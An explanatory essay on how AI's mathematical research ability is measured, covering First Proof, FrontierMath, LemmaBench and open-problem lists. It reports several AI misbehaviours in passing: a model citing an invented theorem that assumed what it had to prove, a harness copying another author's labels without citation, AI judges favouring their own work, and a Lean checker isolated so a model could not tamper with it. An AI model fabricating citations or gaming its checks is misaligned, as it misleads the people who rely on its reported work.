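Litt explained in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* what he had got wrong. Some of the abilities AI lacked turned out to be easier for it to acquire than he had expected, and others were unnecessary because models' superhuman strengths made up for lacking them. He had also assumed that an AI that could produce one paper at this level could produce any such paper. That hadn't happened, and in August he described the high-quality work AI was doing as "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do".

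Litt had always seen AI's mathematical abilities as uneven, but his view of where they were weaker changed. In the Epoch interview, he thought models were better at optimization than at number theory or algebraic geometry, an assessment that no longer holds up for number theory. In September, he wrote in *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026) that AI was resolving major open questions but arguably still trailed people at building theories, asking questions and explaining. He advised mathematicians against reorganizing their profession around these advantages, because AI was improving faster than universities could adapt.

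*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (August 2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, describes the same gap. It sorts AI's advances into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques, with no substantial new conceptual framework among them. Its two authors guessed that this would change "sooner rather than later". The Riemann proof came three months later, and it is still unclear whether it contains such a framework.

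Several mathematicians at their international congress in July predicted that AI wouldn't be good at theory building. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal and was joining OpenAI's safety team, was unconvinced. He noted in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* that people had earlier said AI would never do mathematics at all, and then that it would never progress from contest problems to research. Epoch's Greg Burnham thought the evidence was consistent both with AI reaching a limit and with its going on to produce new theories. Burnham's view seems right. The failed predictions are a good reason to distrust confident claims that theory building is out of reach, but they concerned tasks that are much easier to check.

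### Theorems and understanding

Even perfect measurements of proof work could miss what many mathematicians are trying to produce. Thurston (1994), in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, argued that their task is to advance human understanding. He observed that people new to computers might print the first 10,000 primes and then discover that they hadn't really wanted a list. He also discussed the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Its computer-assisted proof was controversial, and he thought this was mostly because mathematicians wanted a proof that people could understand, rather than because they doubted the result. He also complained that the usual picture of mathematics as definitions, theorems and proofs doesn't explain where the questions come from.

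Thurston was partly defending himself. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) recounts that Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticized speculative mathematics and used his work on geometry, for which he never published a full proof, as an example. Their reply, *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, praised his essay but objected that he had steered the discussion away from reliability and from proof in the written record. Lean has since made this objection less pressing, because it can verify a proof that nobody understands. But this means that a reliable proof is no longer evidence that anyone understands the result.

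Bessis takes up Thurston's view in the age of AI. He distinguishes "official math", the formal deduction of theorems from axioms, from "secret math", the intuitions and mental techniques that people use to find and understand it. He complains that the profession gives its best jobs to people who prove hard theorems and gives no credit for definitions. He fears that a similar misconception among the public now threatens the discipline's existence. Thurston's early career shows that proving theorems doesn't necessarily help others understand a subject. He proved a string of dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, but did less well at communicating the ideas behind them. Other mathematicians left the subject, and it declined. An evaluator who counted theorems would have recorded his success but missed the field's decline.

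Understanding could probably be measured, at least partly. Litt calls a proof a benchmark of understanding, since a mathematician who proves something new has usually understood something new. That benchmark works poorly for AI, which can produce proofs without improving its users' understanding. Thurston judged mathematics by whether it helps people think more clearly and effectively, so a better test would examine the people who use the AI's proofs. An evaluator could give one group of mathematicians an AI's explanation of a result and another group the bare proof, then set both groups new problems that require the same ideas. The evaluator could also measure how long the readers take to explain the result to a colleague. Thurston thought that specialists in the same subfield can often do this in minutes, even when the written proof takes hours or days to read.

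Such a test would capture only some of what Thurston meant. He listed seven ways to think about the derivative of a function, including as a slope, a speed and the best linear approximation, and someone may grasp one without the others. Litt also doubts that explanations convey much intuition. He can tell his students how to think about an object, but they have to play with it before the advice means much. If an explanation helps only after months of work, a test given the same afternoon would probably score it too low.

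### Alignment research without a proof checker

Mathematicians can at least agree on whether a theorem is true, but alignment researchers often cannot agree on whether a claim is correct. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a metric has improved. In normal science, where he includes mathematics, they rely on experiments or formal methods. In conceptual research they have neither and must rely on thinking and arguing.

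Carlsmith's category is narrower than research that advances mainly through thinking. It excludes mathematics. It also excludes Einstein's theory of relativity, which required a conceptual leap, because physicists could test it with observations and mathematics.

Alignment research includes both normal science and conceptual research. In one experiment, researchers trained language models on insecure code and found that the models became misaligned in other ways. Other researchers can repeat the experiment, vary it and test rival explanations. By contrast, no model was capable enough to try early proposals to keep AI safe by having two systems debate each other, so people had to judge the proposals without that test. Researchers can now run experiments on some such ideas, but a company may have to decide whether to rely on a safety argument before anyone can test it.

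Carlsmith thinks humanity has a fairly weak record of evaluating conceptual research, given how long disagreements last in philosophy and politics. But he doesn't conclude that AI must be bad at it. Philosophers agree more about which work is good than about which answers are right, and agreement about quality may be enough to recognize work at the level of top experts. Conceptual research can also get feedback without waiting for slow physical experiments. In April 2025 he already thought leading models were better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. METR later found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is compatible with his view because producing a decent argument and judging one are different skills.

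He also proposes ways to test conceptual work without a proof checker. Evaluators could withhold recent research results from a model's training data and see whether people outside the specialty can use the model to reproduce them. A similar test might work for theory building. Evaluators could train a model only on mathematics that predates an important definition and see whether it comes up with the definition. This second test would be expensive and would give no credit for a different definition that was just as good.

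He also proposes planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, finding people who can't spot them unaided, and measuring how much AI helps them. This gives the evaluator a known answer to score against. But it tests only for mistakes that someone already knows how to make, and the most dangerous flaw in an alignment argument may be one that nobody has thought of.

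## Tests built from unpublished research questions

Carlsmith's idea of withholding recent results from a model is easiest to carry out in mathematics, because mathematicians often answer a question months before they publish the proof. Until then, a few people know the answer, but no model can have learned it from the literature. An evaluator who collects such questions knows that each can be answered and has a human proof to compare with the AI's. The hard part is grading, and the main tests differ mostly in how they grade answers.

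### Answers a program can grade

Epoch AI designed FrontierMath to take almost no effort to grade, so every final answer is an integer or a symbolic expression that a program can check. Mathematicians write the problems for the test rather than taking them from their own research. Abouzaid and colleagues describe the test as several hundred unpublished problems that take specialists hours to days. Tiers 1 to 3 range from hard undergraduate work to questions for specialists. In July 2025, Epoch added Tier 4, which it intended to be as hard as research.

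The best model at that launch scored about 5% on Tier 4, the hardest tier. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier and solved the only remaining problem that no AI had solved. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

A program that checks only the final answer can't determine whether the model could have proved it. Suppose a problem asks how many arrangements of some kind exist for 20 objects. A model might count the arrangements for one to eight objects by computer, guess the pattern and give the right number for 20. Guessing well from small cases is a useful research skill, but the result is still a conjecture until someone proves it.

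A separate concern is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to some of its problems and solutions. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them, and Epoch, which holds the full set, can compare a model's scores on the problems OpenAI has with its scores on the rest. But a company can also prepare its models for this kind of question without seeing any of the test's problems, because checkable answers suit reinforcement learning.

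Epoch AI's *AI in math* summarizes a May newsletter in which Greg Burnham argued that new reasoning benchmarks cannot have all four of these features: a text-only format, short tasks, easy grading, and problems that human experts do better than AI. First Proof already lacked easy grading.

### First Proof in February

First Proof's eleven mathematicians drew their first ten questions from fields ranging from algebraic topology to numerical linear algebra. Each question had a proof of about five pages or less. Most were lemmas, intermediate results on the way to a larger theorem, and many wouldn't have been important enough to publish alone. The team tried about 20 candidates on public models and kept only those for which the AI turned up no existing answer. It switched off data sharing for these trials, although Google still kept the chats for three days and OpenAI for 30. In February it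 published the questions with encrypted answers and gave anyone about a week to attempt them before it released the key.

OpenAI and Google each posted responses to all ten problems. *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) reports that five of OpenAI's proofs appeared correct, as did six from Google's Aletheia system, although experts disagreed about one of the six. The two companies solved partly different problems, so together they may have solved eight. Public models had solved two in the team's own trials, and a week of work by outside groups added only one more.

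Nobody could establish how much of the difference was due to human help. Google said its system had worked with "absolutely no human intervention". OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* reports that the company facilitated exchanges between its model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style. For some problems, a person also chose the best of a few attempts, and the company acknowledged that the process was "not as clean as we would like". Choosing the best attempt matters a great deal, because an expert who recognizes the correct proof among several has done part of the work. The companies may also have used unreleased models or better supporting software.

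The team hadn't planned formal grading, and the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* reports that some solutions were nearly impossible to vet. Johnson (2026) reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that Lauren Williams could later put the total only at "somewhere around six to eight". The February results showed that AI could prove some unpublished lemmas, but they don't provide a reliable success rate for any system.

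### First Proof in June

For the next batch, the organizers ran everything themselves, under rules described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). A system could call only publicly available models. It received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours, one attempt and no human help. Its developers had to let First Proof publish the code, outputs and logs. OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Three academic teams entered harnesses, which are programs that call models many times and have them check and extend their own work. The harnesses were ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, Momus from Princeton, and one from UCLA.

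The problems came from outside mathematicians, who had proofs of at most eight pages and agreed not to discuss them with any AI except under a zero-retention arrangement. Before the test, they wrote down how novel and difficult they thought each proof was. The organizers tested several public models on the candidate problems, with a 30-minute limit, and discarded two problems when the AI reduced the problem to a known result or found a paper that nearly answered it. None of these models solved any of the ten remaining problems. The organizers couldn't try ChatGPT 5.5 Pro because it wasn't available with zero retention.

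Thirty experts then met at Harvard for two days to referee the solutions, which were labelled with animal names instead of the systems' names. Two or three experts read each submission and recommended one of the verdicts that journals use: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two counted as a pass. A gap counted as minor if the referee trusted a specialist to fix it without anyone checking the fix. A correct and comprehensible proof passed even if it was badly written or referenced. The editors then chose a single verdict for each submission.

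| Problem | Human effort, by the authors' account | ProofCouncil | UCLA | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Several days | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Quick for a good graduate student who knows a related proof; perhaps years otherwise | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | No time given | Minor | Reject | Reject | Reject |
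| 4. Metric geometry | A third of one person's time for two weeks | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5. Stochastic equations | Four to five weeks | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 6. Lattice theory | Four to five months | No output | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | A few hours | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor |
| 8. Matroids | No time given | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
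| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | No time given | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Two to three weeks for a strong graduate student (estimate) | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |
| **Passes** | | **6** | **5** | **5** | **1** |
| **Cost** | | **$3,186** | **$4,799** | **$117** | **$1,014** |

At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil produced nothing on Problem 6 because of errors at OpenAI's servers, and the organizers thought it would plausibly have passed otherwise. Faults also corrupted at least four of Momus's calls, so its score is probably lower than it could have achieved. UCLA's harness used the same base model as OpenAI's entry and passed on the same number of problems, but cost about 40 times as much.

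Human effort was a poor guide to difficulty for AI. Problem 6 had taken Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy several months, and both systems built on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro that returned an answer gave an essentially flawless proof. Problem 4 had taken Larry Guth the equivalent of three or four working days, and no system made substantial progress on the main difficulty. The comparison is rough because the mathematicians estimated their own time. It is also unfair because much of Greene and McCoy's work went into finding out what to prove, which the AI received in the question. They had spent those months attempting a larger conjecture and realized partway through that they could prove something stronger.

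### What the referees found

Even with expert referees, a pass can mean different things. Problem 3 concerns a set of coins that each land heads with probability p. Each coin has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. For which values of p is the total weight of the heads at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights? At p = 0.4 the claim fails for three equal coins, because the heads reach a weight of 0.4 only if at least two coins land heads, and the chance of that is

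3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352.

Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who set the problem, had only a partial answer themselves. They had connected the problem to an old unsolved conjecture and used a partial result on that conjecture to prove the claim for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil missed this connection, which they considered the main idea. But it found counterexamples for nearly all values of p above 1/3 and proved the claim for two families of smaller values, one of them apparently new. All three referees recommended minor revisions.

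The best submission was ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 5, which asks whether a certain random process has at most one long-run equilibrium. ProofCouncil proved that it does by a route the problem's authors hadn't used, and established a stronger intermediate result than theirs. Most successes were closer to known work. Richard Schwartz had based Problem 2 on his own published proof of a conjecture about paper Möbius bands, and wrote beforehand that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that didn't resemble his. All three systems that passed adapted his proof. ProofCouncil in places copied his terminology and even his labels without citing him, and a journal would probably have rejected a human author immediately for that.

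Failed submissions often explained routine steps in great detail and rushed through the hard one. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced its answer to Problem 4 from a theorem it attributed to one of Guth's earlier papers. The paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the statement to be proved. For Problem 5, the model cited a real result but claimed that the result holds everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere. Abouzaid and colleagues thought a non-specialist would have trouble finding that error. Momus tried to prove false statements in its answers to two problems. Referees also flagged missing or incorrect citations in more than half of the 39 submissions.

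Grading takes so much expert time because of these errors. Thirty referees worked for two days, or about a day and a half per submission, whereas ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten answers cost about $12 each to produce. A mathematician who uses the system for real work also loses time to convincing but wrong proofs. The number of passes doesn't account for that time, and a fair measure of the system's usefulness would subtract it.

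### Newer models since June

First Proof ran a third batch in October, testing five systems on ten problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the problems for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. Together, the five systems solved all ten.

A harness doesn't always help. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra among the models used in another entry, MerLean, which solved only four problems. The system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one anyone can download and run), solved none.

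Referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Correctness ran from −1 to 1, and an average of 0.5 counted as a pass. Submitting nothing scored zero, so a system did better to skip a problem when its answer was likely to be wrong. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), only Anthropic's entry, Siege, skipped any problems. It skipped five and answered three of the other five correctly. Five answers are too few to show whether Siege can recognize its own mistakes, but the result gives no sign that its answers were more reliable than those of GPT-6 Astra, which answered all ten problems and got seven right.

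The correctness of AI solutions has improved faster than their citations and exposition. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average rating for exposition.

The October results also make it unlikely that OpenAI's access to FrontierMath accounts for most of GPT-6 Astra's score on Tier 4, since the model solved most of the October problems, which were new and required full proofs. First Proof plans its next batch for January 2027, so the models released in November don't have a First Proof score yet.

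### How much ten problems can show

If a system has a fixed chance of passing each problem of this kind, a score of seven out of ten is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any chance between about 35% and 93%. A system with a 35% chance would score seven or more about one time in 40, and a system with a 93% chance would score seven or fewer about as often.

| Passes out of ten | True rates that fit (95% interval) |
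|---|---|
| 0 | 0–31% |
| 5 | 19–81% |
| 7 | 35–93% |
| 9 | 55–99.7% |

OpenAI's entry went from five passes in June to seven in October. A system with a constant 60% success rate would get at least two more passes on the second test than on the first about a quarter of the time. The problems and the scoring also changed, so *From Solvers to Research* (2026) advises against pooling the batches into one success rate. These two scores alone are weak evidence that models improved over the summer, though there is good evidence of it elsewhere, including Tier 4 results.

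The count of seven problems solved in June can mislead because it combines the results of four systems. No single system solved more than six, and a user who ran all four would still have needed an expert to identify the correct proofs. FrontierMath figures can mislead in the same way. By October 2025, AI had solved 57% of its problems at least once, but that figure combines many attempts.

About 100 problems would narrow the range to roughly nine percentage points on either side. With three referees per problem, as in June, that would take 300 experts. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might come up with only a few suitable questions a year.

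### Larger samples from recent papers

*LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) gets more questions by taking them from new papers. A program extracts the lemmas from a week's preprints, and an AI model collects the definitions and assumptions each one needs. One example reads "If F is reciprocal, then G and H are even", which can't be understood without its context. The added definitions are that F is reciprocal if F(x) = F(1/x), that G(t) = F(eᵗ), and that H(t) = G(t) + 1. The proof then takes one line, G(−t) = F(e⁻ᵗ) = F(eᵗ) = G(t), so a lemma from current research can still be easy.

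The model under test writes a proof, and another call to an AI model judges it. The best model's score rose from 12.3% on lemmas from August 2025 to 29.6% on those from February 2026 and 40.8% on those from April. Peyronnet and colleagues take this as evidence of very fast progress. But GPT-5 was the best model in the first two rounds, so a newer model can't explain the first increase, though OpenAI may have updated GPT-5. The lemmas and filters had also changed. When the judge had to approve every step of the February proofs, GPT-5 scored only 15%. The rise to 40.8% came with both a new model, GPT-5.5, and a new judge.

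The choice of judge affects the April score more than the sample size does. With 120 lemmas, the sampling error is about nine points either way. GPT-5.5 accepted 41% of its own proofs, while Gemini 3.1 accepted 66% of the same proofs and ranked its own work slightly higher. Peyronnet and colleagues sensibly report the strictest judge's figure, but that figure isn't necessarily accurate. In the first round, mathematicians reviewed 44 proofs and upheld between 67% and 83% of the judge's acceptances, depending on the model. They didn't measure how many good proofs the judge had rejected, and no human has checked the later rounds.

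IMProofBench, from the team that later built ProofCouncil, has subquestions with definite answers that a program can mark, but an expert still has to read the full proof, according to Abouzaid and colleagues. The problems are private, so successive models can attempt the same set, whereas First Proof needs ten new problems for every batch. But each test of a commercial model sends private problems to an outside company, so the risk of a leak grows with use. First Proof's problems become public after one use, so a later leak can't affect its results.

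The proofs of LemmaBench's lemmas are already online, so the test is most reliable when the model can't search the web and its training ended before the papers appeared. Another problem is that mathematicians increasingly use AI. Epoch found that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April. As AI writes more of the lemmas, tests built from them will increasingly measure whether models can prove what other models have already proved.

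The tests also cover different parts of mathematics. Combinatorics supplied 60 of LemmaBench's 376 lemmas from August 2025 and number theory only two, partly because the number of lemmas varies widely from paper to paper. First Proof balances the fields by hand. Requiring answers that a program can check narrows the choice of problems far more. Peyronnet and colleagues note that ArXivMath, which draws such problems from recent papers, obtained 40 from two months of preprints, while LemmaBench obtained about 400 lemmas from two weeks. Leading models scored about 60% on ArXivMath at a time when they scored about 15% on LemmaBench. The grading methods differ, but the gap suggests that finding an answer is often easier for AI than proving a lemma.

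### From a score to research ability

No mathematician took the test, so seven out of ten does not measure the share of a mathematician's work that AI can do. Scientific American reported the June results under the headline *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, and Nature wrote that the models fell short of top mathematicians. The specialists who contributed each problem had solved it in their own field, with as much time as they needed. Very few people could have passed five of the ten within a day, because the problems came from ten different fields. By that standard, the systems did better than any individual would have, although they did worse than the ten groups of specialists combined.

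The selection of problems biases the scores in both directions. The organizers had seen several public models fail on every problem in the June batch, so these problems were probably harder for AI than an average lemma. But each problem had a short proof and a clear statement, and research problems often have neither. The limit on proof length excludes any theorem whose proof takes 50 pages, however important.

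The most serious limitation is that people posed every question, so the scores measure only how well AI can prove results. Abouzaid and colleagues write that they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

Knowing that an answer exists also helps. A mathematician who knows a question has an eight-page proof will persist with an approach that might otherwise look hopeless, and can ignore methods that would take hundreds of pages. GPT-6 Astra had no such assurance when Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave it 68 open Erdős problems, and it settled only 3% of them. Bloom chose the problems partly for their difficulty, so the missing assurance explains only part of the drop from 70%.

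## Open problems: success rates on fixed lists and counts of discoveries

Open problems avoid the usual form of contamination, because no model can have learned an answer that nobody has found. They also test directly whether AI can add to mathematics. But most news about AI's work on them comes from announcements, and Terence Tao said in a lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom quote that "successes are announced and failures are not". Announcements also tend to omit what the attempts cost and how much a mathematician guided the model. If evaluators fix a list of problems in advance and record every attempt, they can report these details and calculate a success rate.

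Evaluators have tried very different lists. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom picked 68 conjectures for their interest and difficulty. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) used 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. Most of these conjectures have probably had little attention. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of 50 problems that mathematicians proposed and a three-person editorial board vetted. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew 200 conjectures at random from recent papers.

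| List | Problems | Allowance per problem | Check | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | One attempt, $300 | Lean | 2 resolved (3%) |
| OEIS Open | 492 | One attempt, $50 | Lean | 147 resolved (30%) |
| OEIS Open Lite (random subset) | 100 | One attempt, $200 | Lean | 44 resolved (44%) |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | 50 | Four attempts, a million output tokens each | A program written for each problem | Epoch reports no percentages |
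| Random sample of recent conjectures | 200 | Up to three attempts, typically $1–3 in total | Review by another AI instance | About 105 apparent resolutions (just over half) |

### Famous problems and neglected ones

The rates differ largely because the problem sets differ, so a model's rate on one set is not its success rate on open problems in general. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 of the 100 conjectures in the smaller OEIS set but none of the 68 Erdős conjectures, even with a larger budget. GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 43% of the same OEIS set and none of the Erdős conjectures.

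The OEIS conjectures come from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. An earlier research team began with 2,649 of them and had Google's Gemini choose 500 that seemed interesting, weren't famous and looked suitable for automatic proof. One author, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of the 492 that Adamczewski used. For nearly half of the 492, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references. Some of the Lean translations may be wrong, and a mistranslated conjecture is probably easier to resolve than the original.

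Bloom chose his problems in nearly the opposite way. He runs a website that collects the problems Paul Erdős posed or popularized, and 652 of them were open when he drew up his list. He had criticized people for treating the whole site as a benchmark, because many of the problems AI had solved there were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. So he chose the hardest and most interesting ones, each of which would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it. He admits the choice is personal. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which different pairs never have the same sum.

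One of the 68 problems dates from 1931 and concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The goal is to make the largest number in the set as small as possible. For n = 4, the powers of two (1, 2, 4 and 8) work, but so does the set 3, 5, 6 and 7, which has a smaller maximum. Erdős conjectured that the largest number can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best previous construction brought it down to about 22% of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes for large enough sets.

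That disproof isn't counted in the model's 3% score because it cost $405, which was over the $300 limit. OpenAI hadn't yet published the model's prices, so the evaluators had calculated its costs at another model's lower rates and accidentally let it go over. They later excluded any result whose actual cost exceeded that limit. With a limit of $405, the score would have been 4%.

Failed attempts account for most of the cost. Claude Opus 4.8's successes on OEIS conjectures cost about $10 on average, but its 345 failures cost up to $50 each, which brings the total to as much as $127 per resolved conjecture. GPT-6 Astra's two counted successes on the Erdős list cost $218 and $247. With failures included at $300 each, the cost per resolution is about $10,000, which could still be good value for a problem that specialists have worked on for decades.

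With one attempt per problem, two successes against none could be luck. But Adamczewski and Bloom ran GPT-6 Astra on the same list many more times, with various budgets and set-ups. It resolved those two conjectures in all eight further attempts, and resolved three others at least once. The total bill was over $220,000. Among the 61 conjectures it attempted more than once, 14 of 192 attempts succeeded, and 12 of those successes were on three conjectures. The model evidently has a very good chance on a few of these problems and almost none on most, so repeated attempts help much less than they would if every attempt had the same independent chance.

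On the OEIS conjectures, each tenfold increase in spending raised the share that a model resolved by about ten percentage points. If that pattern continued, raising Fable 5's score from 44% to 64% would require increasing the budget from $200 to $20,000 per conjecture. Neither access to 476,000 mathematics papers nor a more elaborate scaffold made a difference.

### A random sample of conjectures

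Sampling problems at random keeps a curator's taste from shaping the list, but it also loses the curator's knowledge of which problems are worth solving. Jenne and colleagues began with papers posted since February 2026, used AI models to filter out conjectures that weren't really open, and sampled one conjecture from each of 200 papers. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted all of them. A stronger version of the model then attempted the unsolved ones, starting from the failed attempts, and GPT-6 Astra Pro made the final attempt.

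The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. A new instance of the same model reviewed each one and accepted 84% of them. No expert has checked them, and Jenne and colleagues warn against reading the numbers as a rate of newly solved open problems.

The warning is reasonable. Some counterexamples refuted only a conjecture's wording. For example, a conjecture about graphs may fail for a graph with a single vertex because its authors assumed readers would ignore that case. Nine of the proofs settled conjectures that follow-up preprints had already settled, although three of the nine included an independent argument. The AI reviewers judged about 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the first two rounds to be standard examples that a specialist would try early, which suggests that nobody had tried very hard to refute those conjectures. Mathematicians sometimes publish a conjecture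 because they expect someone to make progress on it soon, so a conjecture in a recent paper may be open only because it is new.

The median first attempt in the sample cost 97 cents, so an author could afford to have a model look for easy counterexamples and missing assumptions before publishing a conjecture. This would help mathematics, even though it would add little to a count of solved problems.

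It also shows why evaluators should be cautious about giving partial credit. The unresolved attempts from the last round contained a median of eight statements with proofs, and Jenne and colleagues say they give the impression that a resolution is close. But neither an attempt's length nor the number of statements it proved predicted success in the next round. Later attempts sometimes reported that a key claim in an earlier one was false.

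### What each kind of check excludes

Epoch writes a separate verification program for each problem in FrontierMath: Open Problems. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A program can quickly compare all 222,778 pairs of rows, but there are 2 to the power 446,224 ways to fill the grid, too many to try. In August an Anthropic researcher reported a solution by three people and Claude.

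This approach works only for problems whose answer is an object that a program can test. Most open problems require a proof of a general statement, so they don't qualify. The list is therefore weighted towards combinatorics and number theory, and Epoch acknowledges that AI may be especially well suited to problems of this type.

The programs also can't check a proof that the requested solution doesn't exist. If there had been no Hadamard matrix of order 668, the program couldn't have confirmed a model's proof of this, and Epoch would have had to wait for mathematicians to accept it. Epoch roughly guesses that 10–40% of its problems have no solution the programs could accept, so even a perfect system might satisfy the programs on only 60–90% of them. Some programs accept strong numerical evidence instead of proof. Others were faulty, and in July Epoch removed two problems because their programs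 would not reliably have recognized correct solutions.

Lean avoids these difficulties because a model can submit a proof of the conjecture or of its negation. For the Erdős list, the model worked in one isolated environment and the checker ran in another. Only the proof left the model's environment, so tampering with its own copy of Lean would not have helped the model. The checker rejected any submission that introduced a new assumption, altered a definition or proved a slightly different statement.

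A problem qualifies for Lean only if someone can state it with definitions already in Mathlib, or with a few short additions. Problems about whole numbers and graphs are easier to state this way than problems in much of modern geometry. Even when the statement is simple, the proof may depend on standard results that nobody has added to the library, and rebuilding them can take more work than the new argument. Adamczewski and Bloom think their scores may substantially understate the models' mathematical ability for this reason. Epoch avoided Lean in its list partly to keep mathematical ability separate from skill at formalizing.

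The Lean tests also give no credit for showing that a proof of a conjecture would solve a famous open problem. Mathematicians often accept such a result as the answer for now, because it explains why nobody should expect a proof soon.

Even when a solution can be checked reliably, it may be unclear who solved the problem. When a team used AI to settle a problem about the Mathieu group M23, a collection of symmetries, one member said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI reasoning. Epoch AI first recorded this as a human solution. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for problems that people had solved by directing an AI and would probably not have solved without it, and relabelled several problems. It suggests counting these as AI solutions when an analysis allows only two categories, so the AI total can rise through relabelling alone.

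The list also changes. Epoch removes solved problems, which is why it doesn't publish percentage scores. It has also removed problems it found less notable than it had thought, including one with an AI-generated solution. Each decision may be reasonable, but anyone who uses the list to track progress needs the log of changes as well as the latest total.

### OpenAI's 372 results

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model. OpenAI reported full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions of special cases for another 27%. A complete Lean proof accompanied 42%.

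| What counts as a success | Number | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution | About 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | About 156 | 3.9% |

These are all defensible success rates for the same work. The last is probably too strict, since OpenAI was still adding Lean proofs and a result can be correct without one. The first is generous, because a special case can be far from the whole problem. In the October edition of ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a ranking that AI models produced by comparing problems in pairs, 243 of the 500 problems remain open although some of their special cases are solved. Partial progress on important problems is common and doesn't mean that a full solution is near.

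The model produced no publishable result on about nine in ten of the 4,000 problems. If the release had left out the number of problems attempted, it would have looked like proof that the model can solve most of what mathematicians give it. Publishable results on about one in ten are still remarkable if the 4,000 were mostly major open problems, as Leech and colleagues describe them. But OpenAI chose the problems, so we can't assume they were as hard as those on Bloom's list, where the rate was 3%. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on their main question for at least a decade, each for less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

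Counting failed attempts also raises the estimated cost of each success. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If failed attempts used as much (OpenAI's announcement doesn't give a figure for them), each reported result would take about 32 hours and each full solution about 51. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that three hours cost between $100 and $1,000. On those assumptions, a full solution would cost between $1,700 and $17,000.

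Some of the results shouldn't be averaged with the rest. One of the most striking concerns the zeros of Riemann's zeta function, which determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, so the number of primes up to x differs from the best simple estimate by at most roughly x to the power 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis would lower the power to 1/2. For x = 10¹⁶, ignoring smaller factors, the maximum error is 10¹⁴ with the model's result and 10⁸ with the hypothesis. OpenAI says the result didn't come from its standard procedure, so it probably took much more than three hours and shouldn't count toward that procedure's success rate.

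Some of the results also depend on others. Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions is the question of whether an algorithm can always determine if an equation has a solution in fractions. The model's answer relies on two other new results from the same release, so a mistake in either would leave it unproved. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier. At that point nobody had confirmed that all the Lean statements matched the original problems.

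### Counting discoveries over time

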